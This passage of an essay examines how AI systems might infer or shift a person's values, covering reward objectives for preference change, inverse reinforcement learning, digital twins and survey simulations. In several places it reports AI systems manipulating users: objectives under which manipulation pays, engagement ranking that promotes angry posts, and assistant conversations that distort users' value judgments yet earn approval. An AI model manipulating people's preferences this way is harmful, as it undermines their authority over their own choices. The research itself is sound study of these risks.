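| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections don't count, so manipulation pays |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | The system can lock those preferences in, or lead people into lives they come to hate |
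| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | The system can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
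| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer must justify the choice, and the system may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Inaction is often the only option left |

The fault in the initial reward is the least obvious, since a system that serves only people's original preferences might seem to have no reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. The system encourages him because it serves his original preferences, and he becomes a poet and hates it. The system then keeps him writing poetry because it still acts on those original preferences.

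The examples are deliberately simple, so they don't show how often real systems behave like this. They do show that each objective can go wrong even when the designer knows all the person's preferences and how they will change. Carroll and colleagues also point out that the same numbers could describe influence that looks welcome. Few people would object, for example, if a system coaxed a reluctant beginner into loving the piano. A system therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether it is corrupting its user or educating them, and that judgment has to come from outside the scores, much as Pettigrew's weights do.

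Kanwal and Tran try to supply more of that judgment. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and propose five limits on how:

- A system should not create lasting conflict between a person's short-term wants and deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse the result when looking back.
- The system should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast, compared with a chosen baseline.
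- It should not make the person's factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

The limits work better together than any would alone. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse his conversion, so the second limit doesn't protect him, but the requirement about accurate beliefs probably would. That requirement would not help with a change that involves no factual mistake, such as Maya's growing interest in her work. Much then depends on the limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone, and Kanwal and Tran leave both the size of that limit and the baseline open. They also concede that comparing a system with no intervention is a poor test for someone whose preferences are already distorted by addiction.

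The baseline is a problem in Maya's case too, because an assistant that offered no opinion and drafted no reply could still affect her values. If Friday passes without an answer, the offer lapses and she stays in Leeds, with whatever values another three years there would give her.

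## What behavior can and cannot reveal about a person's values

An assistant that wanted to avoid influencing Maya might stop asking her questions and just watch what she does. Economists and computer scientists have both developed methods for working out what people want in this way. As Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, both groups assume that people act to maximize a reward, a number for how much they want each outcome. They then look for the reward that best explains the choices. Because nobody chooses perfectly, their models allow for random variation, and the two fields have ended up with much the same formula. For Maya's two cities it is

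chance of choosing Vancouver = e^(*V*/σ) / (e^(*V*/σ) + e^(*L*/σ))

where *V* and *L* are the values of Vancouver and Leeds to her, and σ measures how noisy her choices are. If she favors Vancouver on 22 mornings out of 40 and σ is 1, Vancouver is worth about 0.2 more to her than Leeds. The formula gives a figure like this for any mixture of answers, because it assumes from the start that each option has a definite value. It therefore can't reveal that she has no ranking.

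The method can work very well. Rawat and Rust report that Google Maps used records of 110 million trips to learn how travelers weigh things like traffic, distance and scenery, and that its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24%. But this is a favorable case, because most people are good at choosing a route home. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls it well known that the standard models of how people choose are wrong in most applications. They treat mistakes as random, but Daniel makes the same mistake whenever a cigarette is near. Applied to his behavior, such a model would imply that he values smoking outside pubs. Reaching any other conclusion requires a theory of his mistakes.

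### Any values fit any behavior

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behavior alone can't supply such a theory. They describe a person with three things:

- The reward *R* is how much the person wants each action in each situation.
- The planner *p* is whatever turns those wants into action, including the person's biases and weakness of will.
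- The policy π is what the person would do in every situation.

The planner *p* takes the reward *R* and produces the policy π, so *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees π and wants to know *R*. The theorem is that for every reward and every policy, some planner turns that reward into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces that policy.

Suppose Maya's neighbor Helen eats a slice of chocolate cake every night. All of these accounts predict that she will eat another one tonight:

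| What Helen wants | How she acts on it | What would help her |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | She plans well | More cake |
| Nothing | She acts mechanically | Nothing |
| To avoid cake | She reliably does the opposite of what she wants | Taking the cake away |
| Her health, and some cake | She gives in when the box is open | Smaller boxes |

Watching Helen for longer won't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves her ranking the same, whereas here the accounts recommend opposite kinds of help. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if an assistant can't identify a person's reward, then whatever it does, it will do at least half as badly as it could under some possible reward.

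The theorem is compatible with the latent-value view that Helen has definite values. She may in fact love cake, even though an observer would need to assume something about her planning to discover it. But the theorem undermines the hope that enough data would reveal her values without any assumptions.

### Why the simplest account is not the right one

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. One might expect this to rule out the idea that Helen hates cake. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, and argue that the preference for simplicity fails:

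1. Any account of Helen has to reproduce everything she does, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behavior.
2. The mechanical account is just that description, plus a line saying that she wants nothing.
3. Another account says that at each moment she wants to do exactly what she does, and does what she wants. A third reverses both parts, so that she wants to do anything else and always fails. Each adds only a few lines to the description.
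4. A sensible account has to say which of her actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are, which takes much more information.

So the silly accounts are shorter than the sensible one. This relies on step 4, which is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgments of what is irrational vary between cultures, between individuals, and even within one person after hearing an argument. They add that thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple recipe. This makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it. A related result doesn't depend on step 4. If we reverse both Helen's wants and her planner in the sensible account, her behavior stays the same and the program barely gets longer, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

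The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Helen is the single character "0" and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claims to "reasonable" languages, which need only short programs for basic steps such as applying a planner to a reward, reversing a sign or picking the action with the highest score. This leaves a gap in the argument, because there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. But the gap does little to weaken their conclusion, because whoever designed the language with the "0" would already have to know which account was sensible.

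Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people want, or what counts as a mistake, that observation can't supply. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions, together with plenty of data, would be enough.

How much we have to assume to infer someone's values from her behavior depends on the question. If Helen eats cake, we can reject the idea that she hates it by assuming only that people get what they want more often than they get the opposite, which hardly anyone would dispute. That assumption doesn't settle whether she is happily eating the cake or giving in to temptation, and people disagree about that even when they know someone well.

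Assumptions about how people learn matter too. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. If the observer assumes only that the person's choices become nearly as good as possible on average, the observer can learn which option is best for them, but no method is guaranteed to reveal how much they value each one. For example, after some years in Vancouver, Maya's behavior might show that she ranks it first without showing how much salary she would give up to go home. If the observer assumes instead that the person chooses by the noisy formula, with increasingly accurate estimates of what each option is worth, the observer can recover those values by counting the person's choices.

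### Ranking only what a person never reverses

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to guide policy by people's choices without working out what lies behind them. Their criterion, written *x* P\* *y*, ranks *x* above *y* only if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available. This must hold across different sets of options and different ancillary conditions. Ancillary conditions are features of the situation, such as the wording or the time of day, that may affect the choice but that the observer treats as irrelevant to how good the options are.

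The criterion can single out an option even for some people whose choices are incoherent. Suppose the version of Maya who picks Vancouver over Leeds, Leeds over Manchester, and Manchester over Vancouver also picks Vancouver when all three are on offer. She never takes Leeds when she could have Vancouver, or Manchester when she could have Leeds, so the criterion ranks both of those pairs. It leaves Vancouver and Manchester unranked because she has chosen each over the other. Vancouver is then the only city with nothing ranked above it, so an assistant could book her a flight there.

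But the criterion can't rank the 100 and the 130 for the present-biased person with a beta of 0.7, who switches to the 100 once it is immediate. The later payment would have to exceed about 143 for the person to choose it both times. With the average beta of 0.938 for money, the criterion would fail to rank the two payments only when the later one is between 100 and about 107, so it is most useful where people are already nearly consistent.

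Bernheim and Rangel argue that asking a person to choose which of their choices should count favors the verdict people reach in advance, because the person would have to make that choice in advance too. They suggest discarding choices that people made while misperceiving their options. *Beyond Revealed Preference* cites their earlier work on addiction, which argues that drugs disrupt the brain's system for forecasting rewards, so that it malfunctions when the user sees something associated with the drug. If seeing his friend's packet has this effect on Daniel, an observer can set aside what he did outside the pub, and his remaining choices favor quitting.

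This is a good reason to discard a choice, because a forecast can be wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's values. It doesn't help with Maya, because dinner with her father doesn't make her misperceive either city. An observer could treat the dinner as an ancillary condition, or as a moment when she sees properly what she would lose by leaving. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts may classify such conditions differently.

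### The inner rational agent

Other economists want a full ranking, so they correct the choices instead of discarding them. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method that Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers conflict. The doctor uses the answers to fit a model that includes common distortions, such as giving losses extra weight, then removes the distortions and follows the preferences that remain. For the present-biased person, the equivalent would be estimating beta at 0.7, resetting it to 1, and concluding that the person really wants the 130.

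Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They point to an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is wrong.

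Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe takes cake or fruit, whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter. SuperReasoner is Joe with perfect information, Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, but with the same feelings as Joe. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle which is better for him overall. If it doesn't, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. He could make up a fixed ranking and stick to it, but there would be no reason to think that Joe had it all along.

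I think this refutes the idea that correcting errors always uncovers a ranking, but it doesn't rule out every correction. Infante and colleagues agree that people who buy the same electricity on a more expensive tariff have made a mistake, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same thing. They would also accept a doctor who tidied up the patient's answers to reach a decision, as long as the doctor didn't claim to have discovered what the patient really preferred. They compare the doctor to an economist who has to assign one home address to somebody with two.

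*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) defends correcting people's preferences without assuming an inner agent. It appeals to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not the reasoning that produced them. This avoids the implausible psychology, but consistency can require Maya to change something without determining what. She could make her prices agree with her choice by lowering the £25,000 for Leeds or raising the £15,000 for Vancouver, or she could keep both prices and choose to stay.

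### Values as the best interpretation

Infante and colleagues assume that a hidden preference would have to be something in the person's mind, which interpretivists deny. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that to have beliefs and desires is to speak and act in ways that make rational sense given those beliefs and desires. Dennett thought that any system whose behavior we can predict well by treating it as rational is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Applied to values, this view implies that Maya's values are whatever values the best overall interpretation of her assigns to her.

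Interpretivists disagree about what an interpretation has to explain. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts Davidson, who starts from facts about behavior, with David Lewis, who asked how to work out what a person believes, desires and means by their words from all the physical facts about them, including what happens in their brain.

Interpretivists can reply to Armstrong and Mindermann that Helen doesn't secretly hate cake. An interpretation on which she fails at everything she attempts makes no sense of her, and no further fact could make it true that she hates it. On this view, the assumption that people mostly pursue what they want is part of what "wanting" means, not a guess about a hidden fact. Davidson could say this and still allow for akrasia, since we can recognize Daniel's lapse as a lapse only because so much else he does makes sense. This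 seems to me the best answer to the sign-reversal problem, though it works only because one interpretation of Helen is so much better than the other.

Two interpretations might also be equally good. Davidson compared some differences between interpretations to the difference between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which record the same temperature in different numbers. Doubling all of Helen's rewards makes only this kind of difference. But if Maya ranks Vancouver first on one interpretation and Leeds first on another, the two call for different replies on Friday. If those interpretations are equally good, an interpretivist will say that the only facts about her values are the ones they share, such as that she loves her father and her work.

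A believer in hidden rankings will answer that when two interpretations fit a person's behavior equally well, the behavior may simply provide too little evidence to choose between them. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that almost nothing can beat, but Bob is betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect him to win because of his confidence. Her call fits both explanations. If Alice were a computer program, reading her code might show which was true. There would then be a fact about what she wanted that her call didn't reveal.

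What people say can help us choose between some explanations that fit the rest of their behavior equally well, but only if we make assumptions about their speech. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy covers everything a person does, including talking, so a Helen who always did the opposite of what she wanted would also say that she loved cake. If we assume that people usually know what they want and say so, we can learn a lot when Helen tells a friend that she wishes she could stop. The people who defended answers they had never given show that this assumption is weaker for loosely held opinions.

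Brain data raise the same difficulty. Alice's code helps only if a variable labeled as the chance of winning stands for that, and brain activity has no labels. To find out what a pattern of activity stands for, researchers would have to match it with what people choose and say, so they would need the same assumptions they used to interpret choices and speech. On Lewis's version of interpretivism, brain data could still favor one interpretation over another, but on Davidson's they matter only insofar as they help predict behavior.

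Suppose researchers overcame this and could tell from a scan which city Maya ranked higher at that moment. If every scan showed Leeds ranked higher, even on mornings when she said Vancouver, that would be strong evidence for a hidden ranking. If the scans showed Vancouver ranked higher on Tuesdays and Leeds on Sundays, the researchers would know how each ranking arose in her brain but would still have to decide which one the assistant should act on.

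## AI systems that model one person's values

The designers of an assistant might try to avoid deciding which ranking is Maya's by building a system that predicts what she will say or choose. They could check its predictions against what she then does, and let it answer the firm once it is usually right.

### Predicting survey answers

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt of this kind. An AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and their views on social issues. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played five games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

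The researchers then gave a language model what they knew about each person and told it to answer as that person would. They withheld the answers the model had to predict and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. In November 2026 they revised the results using a newer model. For the 150 core survey questions, they found:

| Source of the predicted answer | Share that matched the person's first answer |
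|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Simulation given demographic facts, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Simulation given the person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation given both | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these simulations matched people's answers about 92% as well as the people matched their own. That ratio makes the simulation look better than it is, because giving the most common answer every time already matches 59.3% of answers. Measured from that baseline, the simulation covered about two thirds of the distance to people's own consistency. Some of that gain has little to do with values. For example, a model can infer from an interview that a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

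Richer data did not improve predictions in the games, such as deciding how much money to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations missed a person's choice by 0.27 on average when given only demographic facts and by 0.29 when given the interview and survey. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28. People's own choices differed from their earlier ones by only 0.21, so the simulations missed some lasting differences between individuals. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may bring out the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is involved. This fits the weak link between how willing people say they are to take risks and how they bet.

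Several of the researchers have since founded companies that develop such simulations, though they designed the study and collected the data before that.

### What self-agreement leaves open

Park and colleagues use people's own consistency as a benchmark because it would be unfair to expect a simulation to reproduce answers that people don't repeat themselves. They mention measurement error, uncertainty and real change as reasons why answers vary. These explanations have different implications for how well a perfect simulation could do. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that every question had two possible answers. Each of these accounts would then produce agreement of 79.5%:

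| Explanation | What people are like | Best possible match with their first answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | They have a settled answer to every question and give it 88.4% of the time | 88.4% |
| Construction | They have settled answers to 59% of the questions and answer the rest at random | 79.5% |
| Change | They always answer accurately, but change their minds about 20.5% of the questions | 100% |

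Self-agreement is therefore an upper limit on predictive accuracy only if the construction account is right. On the other two accounts, someone who knew a person's values perfectly would match that person's first answers better than the person does two weeks later, so 72.8% is further from perfect than it looks.

Change probably explains little, since few attitudes of this kind shift in two weeks. Error and construction are harder to tell apart. A third round of questions wouldn't help, because with two possible answers, the share of people who answer the same way three times can be calculated from the share who do so twice. A fourth round would help a little. If nobody remembers their earlier answers, 61% of answers would be the same all four times under the error account and 64% under the construction account.

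Answers that people construct when asked can still be consistent. Someone who has never thought about a question might put together the same answer from the same concerns in two surveys, even though they had no view before the first.

### Telling one person from another

A system can predict the most common answer without knowing anything about the individual, so a better test is whether it can tell people apart. Olivier Toubia and colleagues made this easier to study by publishing Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans. A language model given a person's answers in its prompt is called that person's digital twin. In the original tests, the twins predicted withheld answers with about 72% accuracy, which is 88% of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions twice.

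Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, compared digital twins, models given a person's answers to more than 500 questions, with the same people in 19 new studies on subjects such as privacy, politics and luxury goods. They measured accuracy by distance, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for models given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for models given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers. On this measure, the earlier answers added almost nothing to the demographic facts.

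The twins ranked people on a given question somewhat better than the demographic models did, with an average correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.15. If the scores are bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.20 means that a twin system would correctly pick the higher scorer of two people about 56% of the time.

Some earlier results look much better because researchers calculated the correlation across questions for each person, instead of across people for each question. As with the profile correlations in the values surveys, a system can do well on the first measure just by predicting what most people think. Zhang and Ma (2026) calculated both in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Correlations across each person's answers were medium to large, whereas correlations across people for single questions were mostly below 0.30 and no better than chance on about half of the tasks.

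Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling digital twins' answers among the people they represent would leave the averages unchanged, but the answers would then contain no information about any individual. In their tests, twins could reproduce the average effects of experiments while showing little about who differed from the average. Newer models and more information about each person did not reliably fix this.

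Park and colleagues had more encouraging results. Their best simulations matched the person they represented 73% of the time, compared with 64% for a simulation with no personal information. The most likely reason their results differ from Peng and colleagues' is that the two studies asked different kinds of questions. A person's views on religion, family and politics predict their other views on the same subjects well, but Peng and colleagues asked about many unfamiliar situations. An assistant might therefore be able to predict how Maya would vote long before it could predict whether she would emigrate.

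Twins are also more rational than people. Zhang and Ma tested them for 16 well-known biases that the original participants had shown, and the twins reproduced between 5 and 11, depending on the model. When asked about a vaccine that carries its own risk, roughly 45% of people typically refuse it, but the twins refused less than 10% of the time. In an anchoring task about African countries, most models ignored the anchor and gave the correct number.

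An AI twin of Maya would probably put the same price on her life in Leeds whatever number she had just heard. This consistency comes from the language model, which would be equally consistent on behalf of her neighbor, so it is no evidence that Maya had a considered price that her own answers obscure.

### When people don't reason by weights

A system that decides on someone's behalf should perhaps reach the same answers as that person and reason the same way. Researchers who model moral judgments often assume that people give each relevant fact a fixed weight and add up the results. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, examined this assumption by asking 20 Americans to explain which of two patients should receive a kidney. People often reverse this kind of judgment from one session to the next.

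Many of the interviewees thought that adding up weights was the closest description of what they did, but they could say only which facts mattered more, not by how much. Their explanations also conflicted with the assumption of fixed weights. Half of them used thresholds or adjusted the facts in other ways. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter because "the suffering is enormous in both situations," whether one child or two might lose a parent.

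Suppose this person would choose a patient with one child over a childless patient who would gain five more years of life, and would also choose a patient with one child over a patient with two children who would gain one year less. A child must count for more than five years in the first choice and less than one year in the second. No single weight fits both, so a weighted model would have to treat one choice as a mistake, although both follow from a rule the person can state.

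Other interviewees counted only young dependents, or gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. Four changed their opinions during the conversation. One first said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't matter, then started using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life.

A more flexible model could learn thresholds and exceptions, but it would need more answers from each person and would be harder for that person to check. It would still have to deal with people who change their rule as they explain it. The 20 interviews are too few to show how common any of this is, and people who have to justify a choice may come up with a tidier rule than the one they used. Still, the interviews suggest that some of the inconsistency in kidney judgments comes from fitting the wrong model, not from people lacking a view.

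### People judging an AI's account of their values

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat over several weeks with a friendly bot called Day, which they had not instructed to ask about values. An AI system then used the chats to predict each person's answers to a 57-item Schwartz values questionnaire. About 64% of its predictions fell within one point of the person's own answer on a six-point scale. Two sets of random answers would come that close 44% of the time.

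In a blind comparison, 15 of the 20 participants preferred the chart based on their own questionnaire to the one based on the AI's answers. Yet 13 ended the study convinced that AI can understand human values. The system's written explanations seem to be a large part of the reason. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the system rated it 2 because he had never mentioned it. After reading the explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it."

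He may have learned something about himself, since people sometimes tick what they think they ought to care about. Or he may have accepted a fluent explanation of an answer that wasn't his, as the annotators did when researchers swapped their choices. Yun and colleagues lean towards the second reading and warn that users may defer too readily to such explanations. Another participant was harder to persuade. The system had concluded that he cared little about wealth partly because he had eaten a cheap kebab for lunch, and he called this reasoning "super forced."

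This makes a user's approval a poor test of such a system. If people revise their view of themselves to fit the system's account, the match improves whether or not the account was right. A designer could reduce the problem by recording people's ratings before showing them anything, as Yun and colleagues did, but those ratings contain mistakes too. One participant realized she had misread some questions, and another thought Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of the scale.

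### Clicks, approval and regret

Companies that rank social media posts have modeled individual users for years, largely from what they click on and how long they stay. In a 2022 paper, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan showed why this can go wrong when users have inconsistent preferences. In their model, a user has a reflective side, which would stop scrolling when the posts are no longer worth the time, and an impulsive side, which sometimes keeps going anyway.

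In a simplified version, suppose a feed has 13 posts that Maya would be glad to have seen. After those, there is a 50% chance at each step that impulse carries her on to another post, so she looks at one extra on average, or 14 in all. A second feed has only five worthwhile posts, but the chance that impulse carries her on is 90%, so she looks at nine extra on average, again 14 in all. A company that counts views can't tell the feeds apart, although she values the first far more.

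Smitha Milli and colleagues tested for such a gap on Twitter. They showed users the posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking had chosen for them and the posts they would have seen in chronological order, and asked what they thought of each. The ranking favored angry posts hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected, and said these made them feel worse about their opponents. Ranking the same material by what users said they wanted reduced the anger, but also risked showing people fewer views they disagreed with.

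This is good evidence that clicks and stated wishes differ, but not that stated wishes are always the better guide. A user might enjoy political arguments, feel a little ashamed of it, and so say they want to see fewer of them. Someone who resolves to read calmer news may be in Daniel's position on New Year's Day, or may only be giving a researcher the respectable answer.

AI assistants raise a similar problem, because companies train them partly on which replies people like. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are inauthentic, or their actions don't fit their values. Values here are lasting principles in Schwartz's sense, which the paper says each person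 has to discover for themselves. A judgment is inauthentic if, for example, someone who cares about a forest is pressured, without realizing it, into thinking that economic needs should come first.

A transcript seldom shows what someone authentically values, so the researchers measured only the potential for distortion. They compare it to a doctor's control over a patient's access to drugs, which creates a potential for misuse whether or not the doctor misuses it. The potential for distorted value judgments arises when users leave moral questions to the AI, for example by repeatedly asking whether a partner is a bad person and accepting the answer. Severe potential for each kind of distortion appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind.

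Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was well below average in conversations with signs that users had acted against their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then writing "it wasn't me."

People who rate conversations aren't typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings may partly reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, which is not always a mistake. But if a company took a thumbs-up as a sign that a reply served the user's values, it would sometimes be wrong, judging by what the user later said.

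### Does the measure need definite values?

The definition of distortion assumes that a person already holds a value that a judgment could misrepresent. Suppose Maya asks Claude whether her career or her family should come first, and adopts the answer. If she had not ranked the two, there was no ranking for the answer to misrepresent. But an answer that persuaded her that her father's care is unimportant would still be a distortion, because she definitely cares about it. The definition therefore works for settled concerns but cannot be applied to many close calls.

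The measure of potential is less demanding, since it records only that someone has handed over a judgment. A classifier could correctly flag Maya's conversation whether she had a hidden ranking, a different one for each role, or none. If she had none, there would be even more reason for concern, because the AI would be creating her ranking instead of misreporting it. The objection would then be that she had too little part in a decision that was hers to make, so "distortion" would be the wrong word.

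Using regret as the standard gives authority to the person's later judgment. That is often sensible, but a woman who regrets messaging her former partner may mostly regret that he blocked her, and might have called the same message honest if he had come back. People can also fail to regret real distortions. Most users who adopted false beliefs in these conversations kept believing them.

### What a good prediction would prove

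Suppose a future simulation of Maya predicted nineteen of every twenty answers she gave about the move, including when she would say Vancouver and when she would say Leeds. Her answers would then clearly not be random, and if they followed her surroundings, that would strongly support the context-indexed view. But the simulation could be just as accurate if she made up each answer on the spot in a regular way. For example, the prices people give after seeing an anchor are partly predictable even if they had no price in mind beforehand.

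Failed predictions are also hard to interpret. In the economic games, people repeated their own choices more closely than any simulation predicted them, so the simulations failed to capture something real about those people. When people don't repeat their answers and a simulation can't predict them either, the people may have no stable values to predict, or the model may be poor.

Simulations have accurately predicted people's withheld answers on the General Social Survey from their answers on other subjects. This gives some support to the latent-value view for broad attitudes, because such accuracy would be unlikely unless something lasting connected the answers. None of these studies tested a decision like Maya's, which she will make once, with high stakes and two of her lasting concerns in conflict.

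If the assistant accepts the job on Friday because it predicts that she would, she will never make the choice that could have shown the prediction to be wrong. Even if she is happy in Vancouver three years later, that wouldn't confirm the prediction, because she expected the move to change what she cares about.

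## What a person would value under ideal conditions

A system that predicts Maya's choices will reproduce her mistakes. If she takes the job because she wrongly believes that her father's illness has stopped progressing, an accurate simulation will reproduce both the choice and the false belief behind it. Many philosophers have therefore considered what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, rather than what they want now. On the strongest version of this idea, a person's real values are the wants that would remain after these improvements.

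In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered the idea that a person's future good might be whatever they would desire now if they could accurately foresee the consequences of every option. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which the user crazy88 co-wrote, illustrates the idea's appeal and a difficulty with it. Someone who reaches for a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, would not want it if they knew what it was. But someone who plans to see a film needs to look up the times, and a fully informed version of them would not want to, because they would already know. Later philosophers therefore often ask what the improved version of a person would advise the ordinary one to want.

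### Four kinds of improvement

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing desires with a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. The procedure excludes praise, prestige, rewards, punishments and relaxation exercises. Brandt calls a desire irrational if it would fade under this procedure, and rational otherwise.

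Some desires may resist any amount of information because people learned them very young, and Brandt accepted the odd consequence that these count as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic who has lost his family, job and friends, and knows why, would then have a rational desire to drink. Sennett suggests a third category, neither rational nor irrational, for desires that facts can't affect. Daniel's craving and Maya's love for her father might both belong there, but most people would want to treat them differently.

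Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, has an improved version of a person judge what is good for that person. Lonnie, a traveler abroad, feels ill and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his situation, and he makes no mistakes in working out how to get what he wants. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want to want if he were in Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear liquids. Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts about him that would lead Lonnie-Plus to give this advice, not because of the advice itself. This is close to the latent-value view, because it implies that there is something about Maya for an adviser to discover.

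Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, holds that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. To value something is to want to want it, and the ideal conditions involve imagining it as fully as possible. Maya would imagine a wet February evening alone in Vancouver as fully as a Sunday in Leeds, and then see which life she wanted to want.

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Crazy88 and a co-author consider the same procedure for one person.

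| Proposal | What changes | Who or what judges |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt | Desires, through repeated contact with facts | Nobody: a desire survives or fades |
| Railton | Knowledge, imagination and reasoning about means | An improved self, who advises the present one |
| Lewis | How fully the person imagines the option | The person, by what they then want to want |
| Yudkowsky, for one person | Knowledge, speed of thought and character | The changed person, as an AI predicts them |

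All four would keep Lonnie away from the milk. Maya is harder, because she may not be wrong about any fact.

### Why improved desires should count

In 2005 David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that desires make things good should bother to improve them. Sobel (2009) summarizes his argument in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. Checking a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were always whatever the watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make the watch wrong. Likewise, improving Maya's desires would make sense if they were a way to detect some independent fact about what is good for her. If her desires determine what is good for her, her present ones should be enough.

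Someone who holds the latent-value view can accept the comparison and treat improvement as better measurement. Sobel, who thinks that desires do make things good for people, replies with the example of testing which ice cream flavor someone likes most. A careful test would cleanse their palate between samples, vary the order and make sure they hadn't just brushed their teeth. These steps ensure that the preference is for the flavor itself and not for the flavor mixed with toothpaste, without assuming that a correct answer exists before the test. Information likewise ensures that Maya's desire is for life in Vancouver as it would be, not as the firm's brochure presents it.

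This is a good answer as long as the sampling doesn't change the person. Tasting a spoonful of pistachio barely changes someone's tastes, but Maya expects three years in Vancouver to change what she cares about.

### Comparing lives from the inside

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had himself argued that no single improved self could compare all the lives open to a person. The argument, which crazy88 and the co-author also set out, runs roughly like this:

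1. People can fully evaluate some lives only by living them.
2. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias.
3. So an adviser who lived the lives in turn, and remembered each, would not experience the later ones as someone new to them would.
4. The adviser would therefore have to forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.
5. But suddenly remembering a life is very unlike living it. The adviser who holds all the memories may be unable to judge what any of the lives was worth.

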